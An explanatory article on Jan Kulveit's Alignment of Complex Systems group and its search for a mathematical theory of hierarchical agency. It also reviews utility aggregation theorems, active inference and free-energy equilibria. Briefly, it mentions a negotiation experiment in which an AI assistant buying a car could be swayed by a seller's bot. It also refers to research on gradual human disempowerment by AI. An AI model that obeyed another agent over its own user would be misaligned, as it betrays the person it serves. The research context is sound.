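# Hierarchical agency: Jan Kulveit and the Alignment of Complex Systems group on agents made of agents

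## What is hierarchical agency, and what does the group want from a theory of it?

A system shows hierarchical agency when it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, that is, as things with beliefs and goals. A company and its employees are the usual example. A state and its citizens are another, and a single human mind may be a third, if it has parts that want different things. Jan Kulveit, a physicist by training, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) group, a small research group at Charles University in Prague that studies such systems. The group works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Kulveit thinks the field lacks a good mathematical description of how an agent made of agents relates to the agents inside it.

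Kulveit's own introduction to the idea, *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), is a lightly edited transcript of a conversation in which he explained the subject to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. He took this approach because several attempts at an ordinary essay had stalled as drafts. Some of the best-known examples are Claude's, with Kulveit's approval.

### Agents made of agents

Kulveit borrows his notion of an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" a person can take toward a system to predict what it will do. In the physical stance, the person works from the laws of physics. In the design stance, they consider what the system is built to do, so they can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time even if they know nothing about its gears. In the intentional stance, they ascribe beliefs and desires to the system and expect it to act sensibly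 on them. A person can take any of the three stances toward anything, but the stances differ greatly in how much effort they require and how accurate the predictions are.

In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit describes an agent as a system whose description in the intentional stance is "short and efficient". His example is a cat chasing a mouse. From those few words, a listener can predict that the cat will turn when the mouse turns. A physical description of the cat would be enormously long, and most of it would be irrelevant to where the cat goes next.

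This definition does not require a system to be conscious or to have a goal written down somewhere inside it. It also makes agency a matter of degree. As Kulveit wrote in the comments under *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), if "agenty" means that the intentional description is a good one in the information-theoretic sense, then the boundaries of an agent are fluid. He does not specify how short the description has to be, or how many wrong predictions to accept for a shorter one. Two people who want to predict different things about the same system could apply the definition and reasonably disagree.

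A superagent is an agent composed of other agents, called its subagents. "Super" refers only to composition, not strength. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own, but not much. Superagents can overlap. A team and the company it belongs to are both superagents that include the team's members, and they may compete for those members' loyalty.

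The company easily passes the test at both levels. Outsiders predict its behavior by ascribing to it goals, strategies and beliefs about the market, and they predict its employees in the same way. Claude proposed an ant colony as another example. Assuming that the colony is trying to survive, grow and protect its queen may predict its behavior better than trying to add up the interactions of single ants. A crowd in a shopping mall fails the test. It contains many agents, but they coordinate little, and an observer learns more from individual psychology and the physics of crowds than from asking what the crowd wants.

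Hierarchical agency needs at least two levels at which the intentional stance is useful, so an ant colony is a less clear example than it looks. The colony behaves like an agent, but if a few fixed rules describe a single ant better than beliefs and goals do, then the colony is made of simpler parts rather than of other agents.

Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory answer to what turns a collection of agents into an agent. His test is empirical, which means modeling the collective as an agent and seeing whether this helps. The test can classify an existing system, but it doesn't identify which features of the system determine the result, so it can't predict which mergers, movements or alliances will start to act as a single agent. Claude also raised a computer network and an ecosystem as possible cases, and Kulveit left open whether either is an agent.

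The single mind is the most contested example of an agent made of agents. Kulveit describes himself as having parts that want to reduce the risks from advanced AI, to drink good tea and to spend time with his partner. One reader of the 2024 dialogue replied that the model fits a mind poorly, that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that it is not very useful. Filan was also unsure about it. Usefulness is the test in Kulveit's own definition, and his support for the example comes mostly from introspection. The case for companies and states does not depend on this example.

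### Horizontal and vertical relations

Relations between agents on the same level, such as two people, two firms or two countries, are horizontal. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, handles these relations well and gives exact meanings to cooperation, defection and threats. Relations between a superagent and its subagents are vertical. The group holds that no mathematics of similar quality exists for these, and it wants a "vertical game theory" to describe them.

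An agent and the agents that compose it influence each other. Employees shape what a company does, and voters shape what a state does. In the other direction, a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal and takes steps to make them so, and a country may do the same with its citizens' patriotism. Kulveit's stock example of this downward influence going wrong is a cult. He suggests that, setting aside the particular leader and doctrine, the trouble with a cult is that the whole gains agency at its members' expense. It becomes easiest to predict members by treating them as slightly robotic executors of the cult's strategy. When asked, members tend to approve of what they are doing, which is one reason the harm is hard to write down formally.

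A superagent can also lose agency to its parts, until it grows weak or falls apart. Cancer came up in the conversation with Filan as a failure of this type, in which one part of the body breaks its contract with the rest. Some vertical relations benefit both sides. A family that functions well has some agency as a unit, and each member can do more because they belong to it.

People already discuss how wholes relate to their parts without mathematics, and Kulveit compares them to people who thought about conflict before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others formalized it. Knowledge of strategy was scattered across military handbooks, gambling theory, board games and ethical treatises. He suspects most people would have thought cooperation too fuzzy and human for mathematics. But a mathematically minded reader might have noticed that understanding failed at similar points in warfare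 and in board games, and guessed that they shared a structure. Kulveit believes the study of wholes and parts is at that stage now, with partial and informal answers in sociology, economics, political science and evolutionary biology. He also cites Claude Shannon's information theory, which gave an exact measure of something many had thought hopelessly vague.

The comparison with game theory and information theory is a good reason to look for a theory of hierarchical agency, but much weaker evidence that one can be found, because both were successful searches and people rarely draw analogies to failed ones. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue made a related point: in economics, politics and psychology, mathematics covers pieces of a system, and people who want to understand the whole combine many tools. Kulveit answered that his problem differs from a typical question in psychology because one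 purpose of the theory is to specify how values ought to change. He expects a mathematical specification to hold up better than a verbal one.

### What a good formalism would have to do

Kulveit uses "formalism" to mean a mathematical language with defined objects and rules. *Hierarchical Agency* sets three requirements for such a language: objects at different levels must be of the same type, the language must be expressive enough to describe real situations, and the objects must be agents, in the sense that they somehow represent intentionality (beliefs and goals).

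"Type" means roughly what it does in programming, where an object's type determines what one can do with it. Suppose a formalism starts with agents, lets them vote, and returns a contract. The contract has no beliefs and cannot vote in another election. If the procedure returned an agent, that agent could have beliefs and vote, so the same mathematics could be used at each step from people to departments to companies to an association of companies. Kulveit calls such a theory scale-free. It treats no level as the real one, and he specifically wants to avoid assuming that individual humans are the only actual agents in the system. The word "hierarchical" does not quite convey this, since a theory with three layers of three different kinds would also be hierarchical.

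One reader, drawing on physics, warned against a framework in which agents and subagents obey the same interactions, because behavior often changes completely between small and large scales. The warning is fair, but it applies to a stronger claim than Kulveit's, which is that agents and subagents can be treated as the same type of object. Game theorists treat both a shopkeeper and a nuclear power as players without supposing that the two behave alike. The approach does assume that beliefs and goals are the right terms for describing agents at every level the theory covers.

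The requirement for expressive power is the loosest of the three. Kulveit explains it with situations he wants the theory to describe: conflicts between levels, a superagent that gains agency while its parts lose it, and bad equilibria such as self-sabotage in people. The requirement that objects represent intentionality excludes some promising work, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, whose objects represent actions better than goals.

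The problem is hard because of the combination of requirements. Using the same type of object to describe an agent and its parts is easy by itself. For example, a theory that represented every agent by its weight in kilograms would be scale-free, since adding two weights gives another weight, but it would be useless as a theory of agency.

Later in the dialogue, Kulveit adds two refinements. The theory must let different levels hold different beliefs, so that a company can be confident in a product that most of its staff expect to fail. It must also let agents have goals about other levels. A corporation that wants loyal employees, for example, has a goal about what its employees want. The theory therefore has to let an agent care about, and try to change, the beliefs and goals of agents both above and below it. Kulveit thinks the most promising place to start is active inference, a theory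 from neuroscience that treats beliefs and goals as one kind of thing.

### Kindness as a target

Kulveit's "Holy grail" would be a formalization that can express concepts like kindness, in the sense in which people advise each other to be kind to themselves. Faced with an inner conflict, a person can suppress some desires or try to delete them, and some people seem to live under what he calls an "internal dictatorship", in which many of their desires are given no weight. Kulveit says he aims for his various desires to gain from being part of him and to "trust the whole". He would like to state the difference between these two arrangements mathematically, for a mind and equally for a state or a company.

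A kind superagent can't be defined simply as one whose parts approve of how it treats them, because a cult that has remade its members' wishes would qualify. The definition also can't forbid the superagent from changing its parts, because Kulveit wants preferences to be able to develop, as a child's do. It would have to distinguish good ways of changing a part from bad ones. This might involve measuring how much each part is able to do before and after the change, though Kulveit acknowledges that how to measure such empowerment is an open question. He also expects a formal notion of kindness to overlap with the everyday word without capturing all its meanings. He has not yet defined kindness, but uses it as a test for a future theory, which should be able to express the concept.

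### The group in Prague

Before founding ACS, Kulveit earned a doctorate in physics at Charles University and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to the biography *Jan Kulveit* from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The same page lists his current subject as "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales".

The group announced itself in 2022 as part of the university's Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute whose staff range from statistical physicists to anthropologists. A nonprofit was set up alongside it to provide money and flexibility. Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed the core, and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were the first collaborators. In the announcement, the group objected that researchers in their field usually pick one boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI,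 and set every other boundary aside. The group expected problems at the different boundaries to interact strongly.

The group named three initial topics: hierarchical agency, alignment with self-unaligned agents, and ecosystems of AI services. Self-unaligned agents are people or groups whose parts want conflicting things. In an ecosystem of AI services, an idea the group took partly from the researcher Eric Drexler, many AI systems of varying power coexist and none can take over the rest. The third topic also involves hierarchical agency, since the group wanted to know how patterns in such an ecosystem might acquire goals of their own.

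Progress on the central topic was slow. The group had promised longer write-ups within months, but Kulveit's dialogue with Claude appeared two and a half years later. When he spoke to Filan in May 2024, he called the theory "a bit of a moonshot" and said it would be hard to work on nothing else. His collaborators at the time were Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Nora Ammann, who had mostly moved to another organization. The Centre for Theoretical Studies' undated page *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists Kulveit, these four collaborators and Marek Hudík.

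In 2024 the group spent most of its time on two more tractable projects. One was a formalism for interactions between boundedly rational agents, which have limited reasoning ability. The other was a set of experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences. In one toy setup, an AI assistant buys a car for its user from a seller's bot, and a good assistant must not simply obey when the bot says the deal is too good to miss. The experiments gave quick results, and the group hoped to use them later to test the theory.

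By the following year the emphasis had moved. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examined how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually takes over human work. That October, in *ACS is hiring*, Kulveit (2025) advertised for a researcher on that subject, another on the psychology and sociology of language models, and a machine learning researcher to turn ideas about AI psychology and the foundations of agency into experiments. None of the jobs was explicitly on hierarchical agency, but the disempowerment job could include "theoretical work on multi-agent dynamics", and ACS Research still listed "what's wrong with prevailing theories of agency" among the questions its small team thinks about.

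## Why do utility maximization and other existing formalisms fall short, according to the group?

Most mathematical work on agents treats an agent as a utility maximizer. A utility function gives every outcome a number, a probability distribution describes the agent's beliefs, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Kulveit objects that this model misses what can go wrong between a whole and its parts, and his usual example is a cult.

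### The cult and its contented members

Kulveit told Filan that the utility functions of a cult's members, if written down, would closely align with whatever the cult wants, because members tend to approve of what they are doing. Comparing the two levels therefore reveals no conflict, although the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the cult.

Suppose a woman can reach eight outcomes before she joins the cult, each a different combination of job, city and circle of friends, and the best of them scores 1 on her utility function. The cult changes what she wants and cuts her off from most of what she could do. Two outcomes remain, recruiting on the street and working in the kitchen, and the one she now prefers also scores 1. Her satisfaction, measured by the utility function she has at the time, stays at 1, but the number of outcomes she can reach falls from 8 to 2, or from 3 bits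 to 1 bit, where a bit is one choice between two alternatives.

A defender of utility maximization can reply that a modeler could track the second number alongside the first. This is correct, and it weakens the example somewhat. The defender can also describe the cult's side of the relationship, because a utility function can rank any outcomes, including those in which other people have particular desires. The model can therefore express "the cult wants its members to be more devoted."

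It is harder to explain why the change is a loss. The woman's old utility function might give her new life a low score, but a ten-year-old's utility function might do the same to an adult's life, and Kulveit does not want to treat growing up as a loss. Counting options is too crude a test, because it treats eight brands of tea as eight separate outcomes, and because a person who marries or trains seriously as a violinist gives up many options without being exploited. Kulveit leaves open how to measure empowerment, so he does not yet have a replacement for the standard model he criticizes.

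### Can a group have a utility function?

Kulveit also objects that when agents combine their preferences, the result is typically not another agent. One of the best-known theorems about combining preferences is an exception.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, looked at how a society should rank lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three conditions. Each member ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires. The group's ranking does so too. And the group respects unanimity (the Pareto principle): if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it strictly better, the group prefers it. It follows that a weighted sum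 of the members' utilities represents the group's preferences:

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b$$

Here $p$ is a lottery, the $U_i$ are the members' utility functions, the weights $a_i$ are positive and $b$ is a constant. The group's $W$ is a utility function, like each member's $U_i$, so it can be aggregated again. A department's utility function can be a weighted sum of its employees' utility functions, and a company's can be a weighted sum of its departments'. Aggregation therefore doesn't always give the wrong type of object.

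Harsanyi's theorem still offers less than Kulveit is looking for. It assumes that the group already has coherent preferences, so it can't explain how a collection of agents becomes an agent. The unanimity condition also restricts what the group can want. If every employee is indifferent to loyalty, the company must be too. Harsanyi's conditions therefore exclude the type of superagent Kulveit wants to describe, such as a company that values loyalty for its own sake even though everyone in it is indifferent to it.

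The theorem also depends on the members agreeing about probabilities. In another invented case, A thinks a new product has a 0.8 chance of selling and B thinks the chance is 0.2. A deal would give A +1 if the product sells and −1 if it doesn't, with the opposite payoffs for B. A expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and B expects 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so both want the deal. But the equally weighted sum of their payoffs is 0 whether or not the product sells, so the group is indifferent to the deal whatever it believes about the product.

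Unequal weights could work for this deal, but no weights work for every deal. Mongin (1993) proved the general result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) give a version for two people in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*. Suppose both people and the group maximize expected utility, the group respects unanimity, and the two people agree on how to rank at least one pair of options. Then, if their utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical.

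A case with two members and two possible states of the world shows why. The group's expected utility has two terms, one for each state, while the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities has four, one for each person in each state. The four terms can reduce to two for every possible option only if one member's weight is zero, or if the members share their probabilities or their utilities, so that the shared part factors out. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) gives a similar result for procedures that build the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If such a procedure also respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto optimality, the group must take its beliefs from a dictator.

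One solution is to let the weights change over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum once it has seen the cake can't do this. With equal weights it always splits the cake, and with more than two thirds of the weight on Alice it gives her everything, whatever the color. To serve both of them as well as possible, the robot has to shift weight toward the person whose predictions come true.

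Critch and Russell show that such a robot still acts like a single rational agent that is unsure whose beliefs about the world are right. But a member who forecasts badly loses influence over what the robot does, even if their wishes matter as much as before.

The other way out is to weaken the unanimity condition. In Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), two gentlemen both want to duel because each is 85% sure of winning. Both rate winning at 1, but the first rates losing at −5 and the second rates it at 0. Their agreement is "spurious" because it rests on beliefs that can't both be right. A group that averages their utilities and takes a geometric average of their probabilities scores the duel at −0.74, against 0 for no duel, so it refuses. When everyone learns that the second gentleman does not have a superior weapon, the score rises to 0.01 and the group accepts the duel, as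 Bayes' rule requires.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had earlier found a rule that takes ordinary averages of both utilities and probabilities, but a group that follows it does not update correctly on new evidence. Dietrich proves that, under weak conditions, only the rule that averages beliefs geometrically makes the group rational at a given moment and over time. The 2025 paper *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* uses the same geometric pooling to combine subagents.

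So a group can be an agent of the same type as its members even when they disagree about the facts, provided it sometimes overrules them when they are unanimous. Kulveit might not mind this, because he wants a theory in which levels can disagree. These results do less to answer his complaint about missing downward influence, because they all calculate the group's preferences from its members' and none describes how a group changes its members.

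### Would subagents turn into one maximizer anyway?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give a more ambitious defense of utility maximization in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that groups of agents have a reason to become utility maximizers even if they don't start out that way. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued the opposite, that a market or committee of maximizers can be impossible to exploit without itself having a utility function.

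Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. When someone offers to replace their pizza with another, they accept only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but not mushroom for anchovy, because John would refuse, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David would. No utility function fits the pair's choices. If "no preference" means equal utility, mushroom equals anchovy and anchovy equals pepperoni, so mushroom should equal pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni.

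The two can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with some other probability David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. As long as such gaps remain in a group's preferences, another contract can make everyone better off. Once the gaps are gone, a utility function describes the group.

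If the argument works in general, a theory of vertical relations loses some of its appeal, because well-run superagents would tend to become ordinary maximizers. But the argument needs many assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell point out themselves. The subagents must have fixed utilities and hold the same beliefs about which trades will come along. They must be free to sign any contract, and their bargaining must not break down. They must also ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts.

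Some of these assumptions look fixable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might handle differences in belief, and the cake-dividing robot example shows how a bet can do this. The mixture of short-sightedness and planning is more of a problem. If John and David can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow an offer of anchovy, they can accept both swaps and get from mushroom to pepperoni without settling how mushroom compares with anchovy.

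The fixed utilities matter most for Kulveit's purposes. A group can reach a single consistent ranking through contracts that benefit every member, or by changing what its members want. A cult and a fair partnership could therefore end up with the same utility function, and an observer who saw only that function couldn't tell them apart. Even if every superagent were a perfect maximizer, its utility function wouldn't answer Kulveit's question about how it treats its parts.

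According to Wentworth and Lorell, most economists now deny that a single maximizer can represent most real markets. They reply that, if the economists are right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. That may be true in some cases, but contracts cost money to write and enforce, and these costs could easily exceed the gains.

### Social choice, markets and Cartesian frames

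Kulveit has assessed only a few formalisms himself. In *Hierarchical Agency* he asked Claude to list others and check them against his three requirements: the same type of object at every level, enough expressive power, and objects with beliefs and goals. Claude thought that game theory represents preferences well but usually has different objects at different levels (players, coalitions and games). It thought mechanism design, the study of designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result, has the same problem, since a mechanism is not an agent. It thought multi-agent systems are usually flat, and that Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices, focus more on actions than on beliefs and goals. It thought category theory, a general mathematics of how things compose, has consistent types, but wondered whether it abstracts away the agents' intentions.

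These verdicts are a language model's first impressions, not the results of a review by the group. Several came with question marks, and Kulveit did not go through them one by one. He replied by adding public choice, which applies economics to politics, and active inference.

Claude's point about game theory holds for the usual models. A modeler can add a company to a game as another player alongside its employees, with its own moves and payoffs, but nothing in the game represents the fact that the company is made up of those employees.

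Kulveit told Filan that social choice theory, which covers voting and other ways of combining preferences, describes only how the parts affect the whole. The theory usually takes voters' preferences as given, which makes it hard to express what it means for a corporation to want more loyal employees.

He is more positive about markets. Traders set prices through their trades, and prices affect which traders get rich and what they do next, so influence runs in both directions. Filan brought up two models from AI research that work this way. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple traders bet on whether the statements are true. A bounded rational inductive agent makes decisions by auctioning control of the next action among many small agents, and the winner receives whatever reward the action brings.

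Kulveit objects that the parts of a market can do too little. They can buy, sell or bid, and allowing even a few deals outside the market changes how the whole system behaves. Employees also talk to each other, give advice and form teams, as Filan pointed out. And Kulveit doubts that a pure market can capture self-sabotage.

He also worries that in a market, traders with less computing power can lose out to smarter ones, so a mind might lose a desire only because the part that holds it argues badly. Filan replied that bounded rational inductive agents depend on a form of welfare. Every small agent keeps getting money, so one that has been unlucky a million times can still bid again. These payments answer part of the worry by keeping weak agents in the auction, but those agents may still never get what they want.

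Kulveit proposes using board games to study a related question. Researchers would start with a position where the chance of winning is known for players of a certain strength, then test whether that chance changes when the players are stronger. A compromise between the parts of a mind might shift in the same way if the parts became smarter, even if their goals stayed the same.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames fall short for a different reason, which is that they don't represent goals. A frame describes an agent by the options open to it, the possible states of its environment, and the world that results from each combination. This gives a flexible way to draw the boundary around an agent and to split one agent into several. It could also record part of what happened to the woman in the cult, because her list of options gets shorter. But Kulveit sees no way to use the frames to express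 that a country wants its citizens to be more patriotic. He had hoped someone would extend them to allow such statements, but as far as he knew, nobody had by 2024. He prefers Garrabrant's later work on factored sets, but thinks it also lacks much of what he wants.

### Organizational economics and compositional games

Readers of the group's 2022 announcement suggested fields that may already study vertical relations. One reader named organizational economics and the economics of vertical integration, which covers when a firm should make something itself instead of buying it. These fields include a lot of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. The same reader warned that these fields have not produced simple solutions, perhaps because the phenomena are complex.

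Organizational economics does explain some things about hierarchies. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes organizations of AI agents that train on collective rewards. Early in training, every specialist in a typical organization reports to a chief executive. Later the chief executive hires a lead developer, which builds the first version of a game for the others to extend. The paper connects this to two older ideas. One is that if everyone talks to everyone, the share of effort each agent spends on communication grows with the size of the organization. The other is Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's 1994 result that, when information takes time to process, the efficient network is typically a hierarchy with one agent as its hub.

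These results concern a different kind of hierarchy from Kulveit's. A chief executive is a member of the company, not the company itself, so the group would call the relation between an executive and a developer horizontal, however unequal it is. Economists also model the firm as a party with its own goals, which is closer to Kulveit's hierarchy. They can use such a model to explain how a firm pays people to act loyally, but they usually treat those people's preferences as fixed, and the cult is a problem because it changes them. For questions about incentives or reporting lines, this field is still the place to start, and there is no need to wait for a new formalism.

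Another reader recommended Jules Hedges's work on compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small ones. Its basic object is an open game, a piece of a game that can be joined to other pieces. Joining two open games makes another open game, so the theory satisfies the requirement of consistent types better than most alternatives, and its players have preferences. But it combines games rather than agents. A company assembled from its employees' interactions would be a larger game with its own equilibria, and someone would still have to add the company's beliefs and goals.

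A third reader wasn't sure whether the group wanted a generic vertical game theory or the design of specific mechanisms, and thought that designing mechanisms in which some of the players are AIs was much more relevant to alignment. A designer can make a particular negotiation or voting rule work well without knowing what all superagents have in common. Designing such rules could solve some of the practical problems for which Kulveit wants a definition of kindness, though it would not give him that definition.

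## How far has anyone got towards a formal theory?

Kulveit hopes to build the theory from active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how brains perceive and act. In this account, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, and mainly the errors in those predictions travel back. In an older picture of perception, signals from the eyes become more abstract as they pass through the brain's layers.

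### Goals as stubborn beliefs

Suppose a man predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea, but his hand is empty. He can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. Proponents of active inference describe both with the same equations. To act, the brain works out which muscle positions are most likely given that the hand will soon hold the cup, and lower layers fill in the details.

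In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit gives two reasons for liking this theory. First, it is meant to express everything as one type of object, roughly a belief, so a goal is a belief about the future that the agent makes true. A company's wish for loyal employees might then be a prediction of loyalty that the company acts to fulfill. Second, in the versions closest to neuroscience, influence runs both ways, with predictions going down the layers and errors coming up.

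A system that only reduced prediction errors would look for a predictable environment, and nothing would drive it to eat or keep warm. The usual solution is a "fixed prior", a belief that new evidence can't change. Kulveit dislikes the name because evidence can normally change a prior. He explained to Filan that a person whose body temperature drops can't learn to expect a cold body, so the prediction error remains until they warm up. Other goals develop from a few such fixed priors. For example, someone who has learned to wear a sweater at 10 degrees Celsius expects to have one on outdoors, and this expectation makes them pick it up.

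Beliefs and goals are therefore not quite interchangeable. The theory still has to specify which predictions the agent revises in response to evidence and which it acts to make true. Filan raised the similar problem that someone who predicts seeing a cup should not be able to satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one.

Kulveit considers it fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists that brains predict their sensory inputs, but says they disagree about extending this idea to action. He is also unsure whether trying to explain all living things this way is too ambitious. He compares the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out which formulations were equivalent. He told Filan he "would not claim we are there yet" with hierarchical agents.

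Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher working on a similar theory, sees another gap. Game theory describes how separate agents bargain and fight, but Ngo knows of no way to describe similar interactions between the goals inside a single active inference agent.

### Free-energy equilibria

The group has connected active inference with game theory for separate agents. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), a workshop paper co-authored by Kulveit, gives each agent beliefs about how events will unfold and a biased probabilistic model in which the events it wants are likely. The agent acts to minimize its free energy, which measures how far the two diverge.

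In the simplest case the agent chooses among actions $a$ with known values $u(a)$, and nothing is hidden from it. If $q(a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$, minimizing free energy amounts to minimizing

$$F(q) = -\sum_a q(a)\,u(a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a q(a)\ln q(a)$$

The first term rewards valuable actions, and the second penalizes concentrating on one action. The precision, $\beta$, sets the balance between them. The solution is to take each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at precision 1 and 99% of the time at precision 5. Tishby and co-authors had already argued in 2015 that free energy is the right objective for agents with limited resources. Hyland and colleagues also let their agents have mistaken models of the world.

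The equilibrium concept adapts Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own behavior. In the adapted version, each agent minimizes its own free energy given what the others do. Hyland and colleagues compare this with joint minimization, in which the agents choose their behavior together to minimize a shared free energy.

An invented game shows how much the results of separate and joint minimization can differ. Two people each decide whether to help the other, which costs the helper 1 and gives the other person 3. Whatever the other does, refusing leaves a person 1 better off, so when they choose separately, each refuses 73% of the time at precision 1 and 99% at precision 5. But each act of help adds 2 to the pair's total, so if they minimize jointly, each helps 88% of the time at precision 1 and almost always at precision 5. Greater precision therefore makes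 the pair better off if they choose together, but worse off if they don't.

*Free-Energy Equilibria* models agents on only one level. Joint minimization is a standard for judging what the agents do separately, and it doesn't make the group an agent with goals for its members. The individual agents have beliefs and goals, as Kulveit requires, but there is no superagent of the same type, so the framework can't express a conflict between levels.

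In *Path Divergence Objective*, Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, again including Kulveit, model a single agent. One parameter sets how rational the agent is, from highly irrational to perfectly rational, and the model reproduces the gap between what people intend and what they do. This is relevant to the theory Kulveit wants, which would cover self-sabotage, but the agent has no parts that could sabotage each other.

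An earlier free-energy model produces hierarchies. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) shows that units with limited capacity do better by specializing, and that the specialists need other units to coordinate them. Those coordinators are members of the system, as a chief executive is a member of a company, so the model doesn't describe how a whole relates to its parts.

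### Does a group of minimizers minimize anything?

In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) found that a group's expected free energy is not necessarily minimized when each member acts to minimize its own. Active inference therefore can't be assumed to be scale-free without further work. They simulated repeated games with two or three players and payoffs that could change over time. Each player held separate beliefs about the internal state of every other player and used them to plan. The players scored their options by expected free energy, which is low for actions likely to bring preferred results or useful information.

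This can happen in the helping game, where two people can each do the best they can for themselves and still do badly together. A group behaves like a single minimizer only if something coordinates its members' choices, and active inference alone doesn't do that.

*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) claims a much closer link. It combines free energy with cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players, called coalitions, can achieve together. It gives each coalition $C$ a value $v(C)$ and defines a free energy for probability distributions over coalitions. This free energy is lowest when each coalition's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta v(C)}$. The derivation is sound, and the result is the same rule as before, applied to coalitions instead of actions.

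The further claim, that the resulting behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium as precision rises, is wrong in general. A follow-up by the same authors, *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), defines a coalition's value as the highest total payoff it can reach. In the helping game, the pair can reach 4 and one person alone can reach at most 3, so at high precision nearly all the probability goes to the pair, and both people help. But each would gain 1 by refusing, however high the precision, so the behavior does not approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof in the first paper moves from the free energy of the whole system to that of each agent without justifying the step.

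The first paper also predicts that as an agent's senses become more precise, its influence on the group first rises and then falls. Bouchaffra and colleagues report this pattern for neurons, schools of fish and teams of learning agents, but all three are formulas with random noise added, not measurements of real neurons or fish. In the neuron model, influence falls only because they added a penalty for high precision and tuned its size. With the formula and penalty they print, influence peaks at a precision of about 3.2, but the paper reports a peak at 0.71.

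The follow-up uses real vehicle paths from Swiss roundabouts. A method that adjusts precision automatically did about as well there as the best fixed setting, without tuning in advance. The follow-up now calls self-organization in such systems a hypothesis. The method may be useful to engineers, but the collective in both papers is a probability distribution over coalitions. It has no beliefs or goals and can't join a larger coalition, so the approach fails two of Kulveit's three requirements.

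Some biologists and theorists think about levels more directly. Bennett (2024) asks whether active inference fully explains why living things adapt so well, and notes that adaptation happens at every scale, from cells to organs to ecosystems, with control delegated downward. Bennett's "Law of the Stack" holds that a higher layer can be adaptable only if the layers below it are adaptable enough. This is a formal result about how higher and lower layers relate, but it covers only their adaptability and leaves open whether their goals are compatible.

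### When two players share an intention

In a comment under *Hierarchical Agency*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a partial answer to Kulveit's open question of when a collection of agents becomes an agent. In Kosoy's toy model, an observer can ascribe intent to a decision if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best option. A tie for best is not enough. Formally, the decision must be the unique maximum over $d$ of

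$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\zeta(d),\;o\sim G(d,w)}[u(o)]$$

Here $\zeta(d)$ is what the agent believes about the world $w$ if it makes decision $d$, $G$ gives the probability of each outcome $o$, and $u$ is the utility function. To test a group, the observer treats its members' choices as one decision and everyone else's choices as part of the world.

Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both flip. The first player might want the two results to match and believe that the second would somehow play the opposite of any definite choice. Choosing heads or tails would then always fail, while flipping would succeed half the time, so flipping is uniquely best. The second player might want the results to differ and believe that the first would copy any definite choice, which makes flipping uniquely best for the second player too. An observer can therefore ascribe intent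 to each of them.

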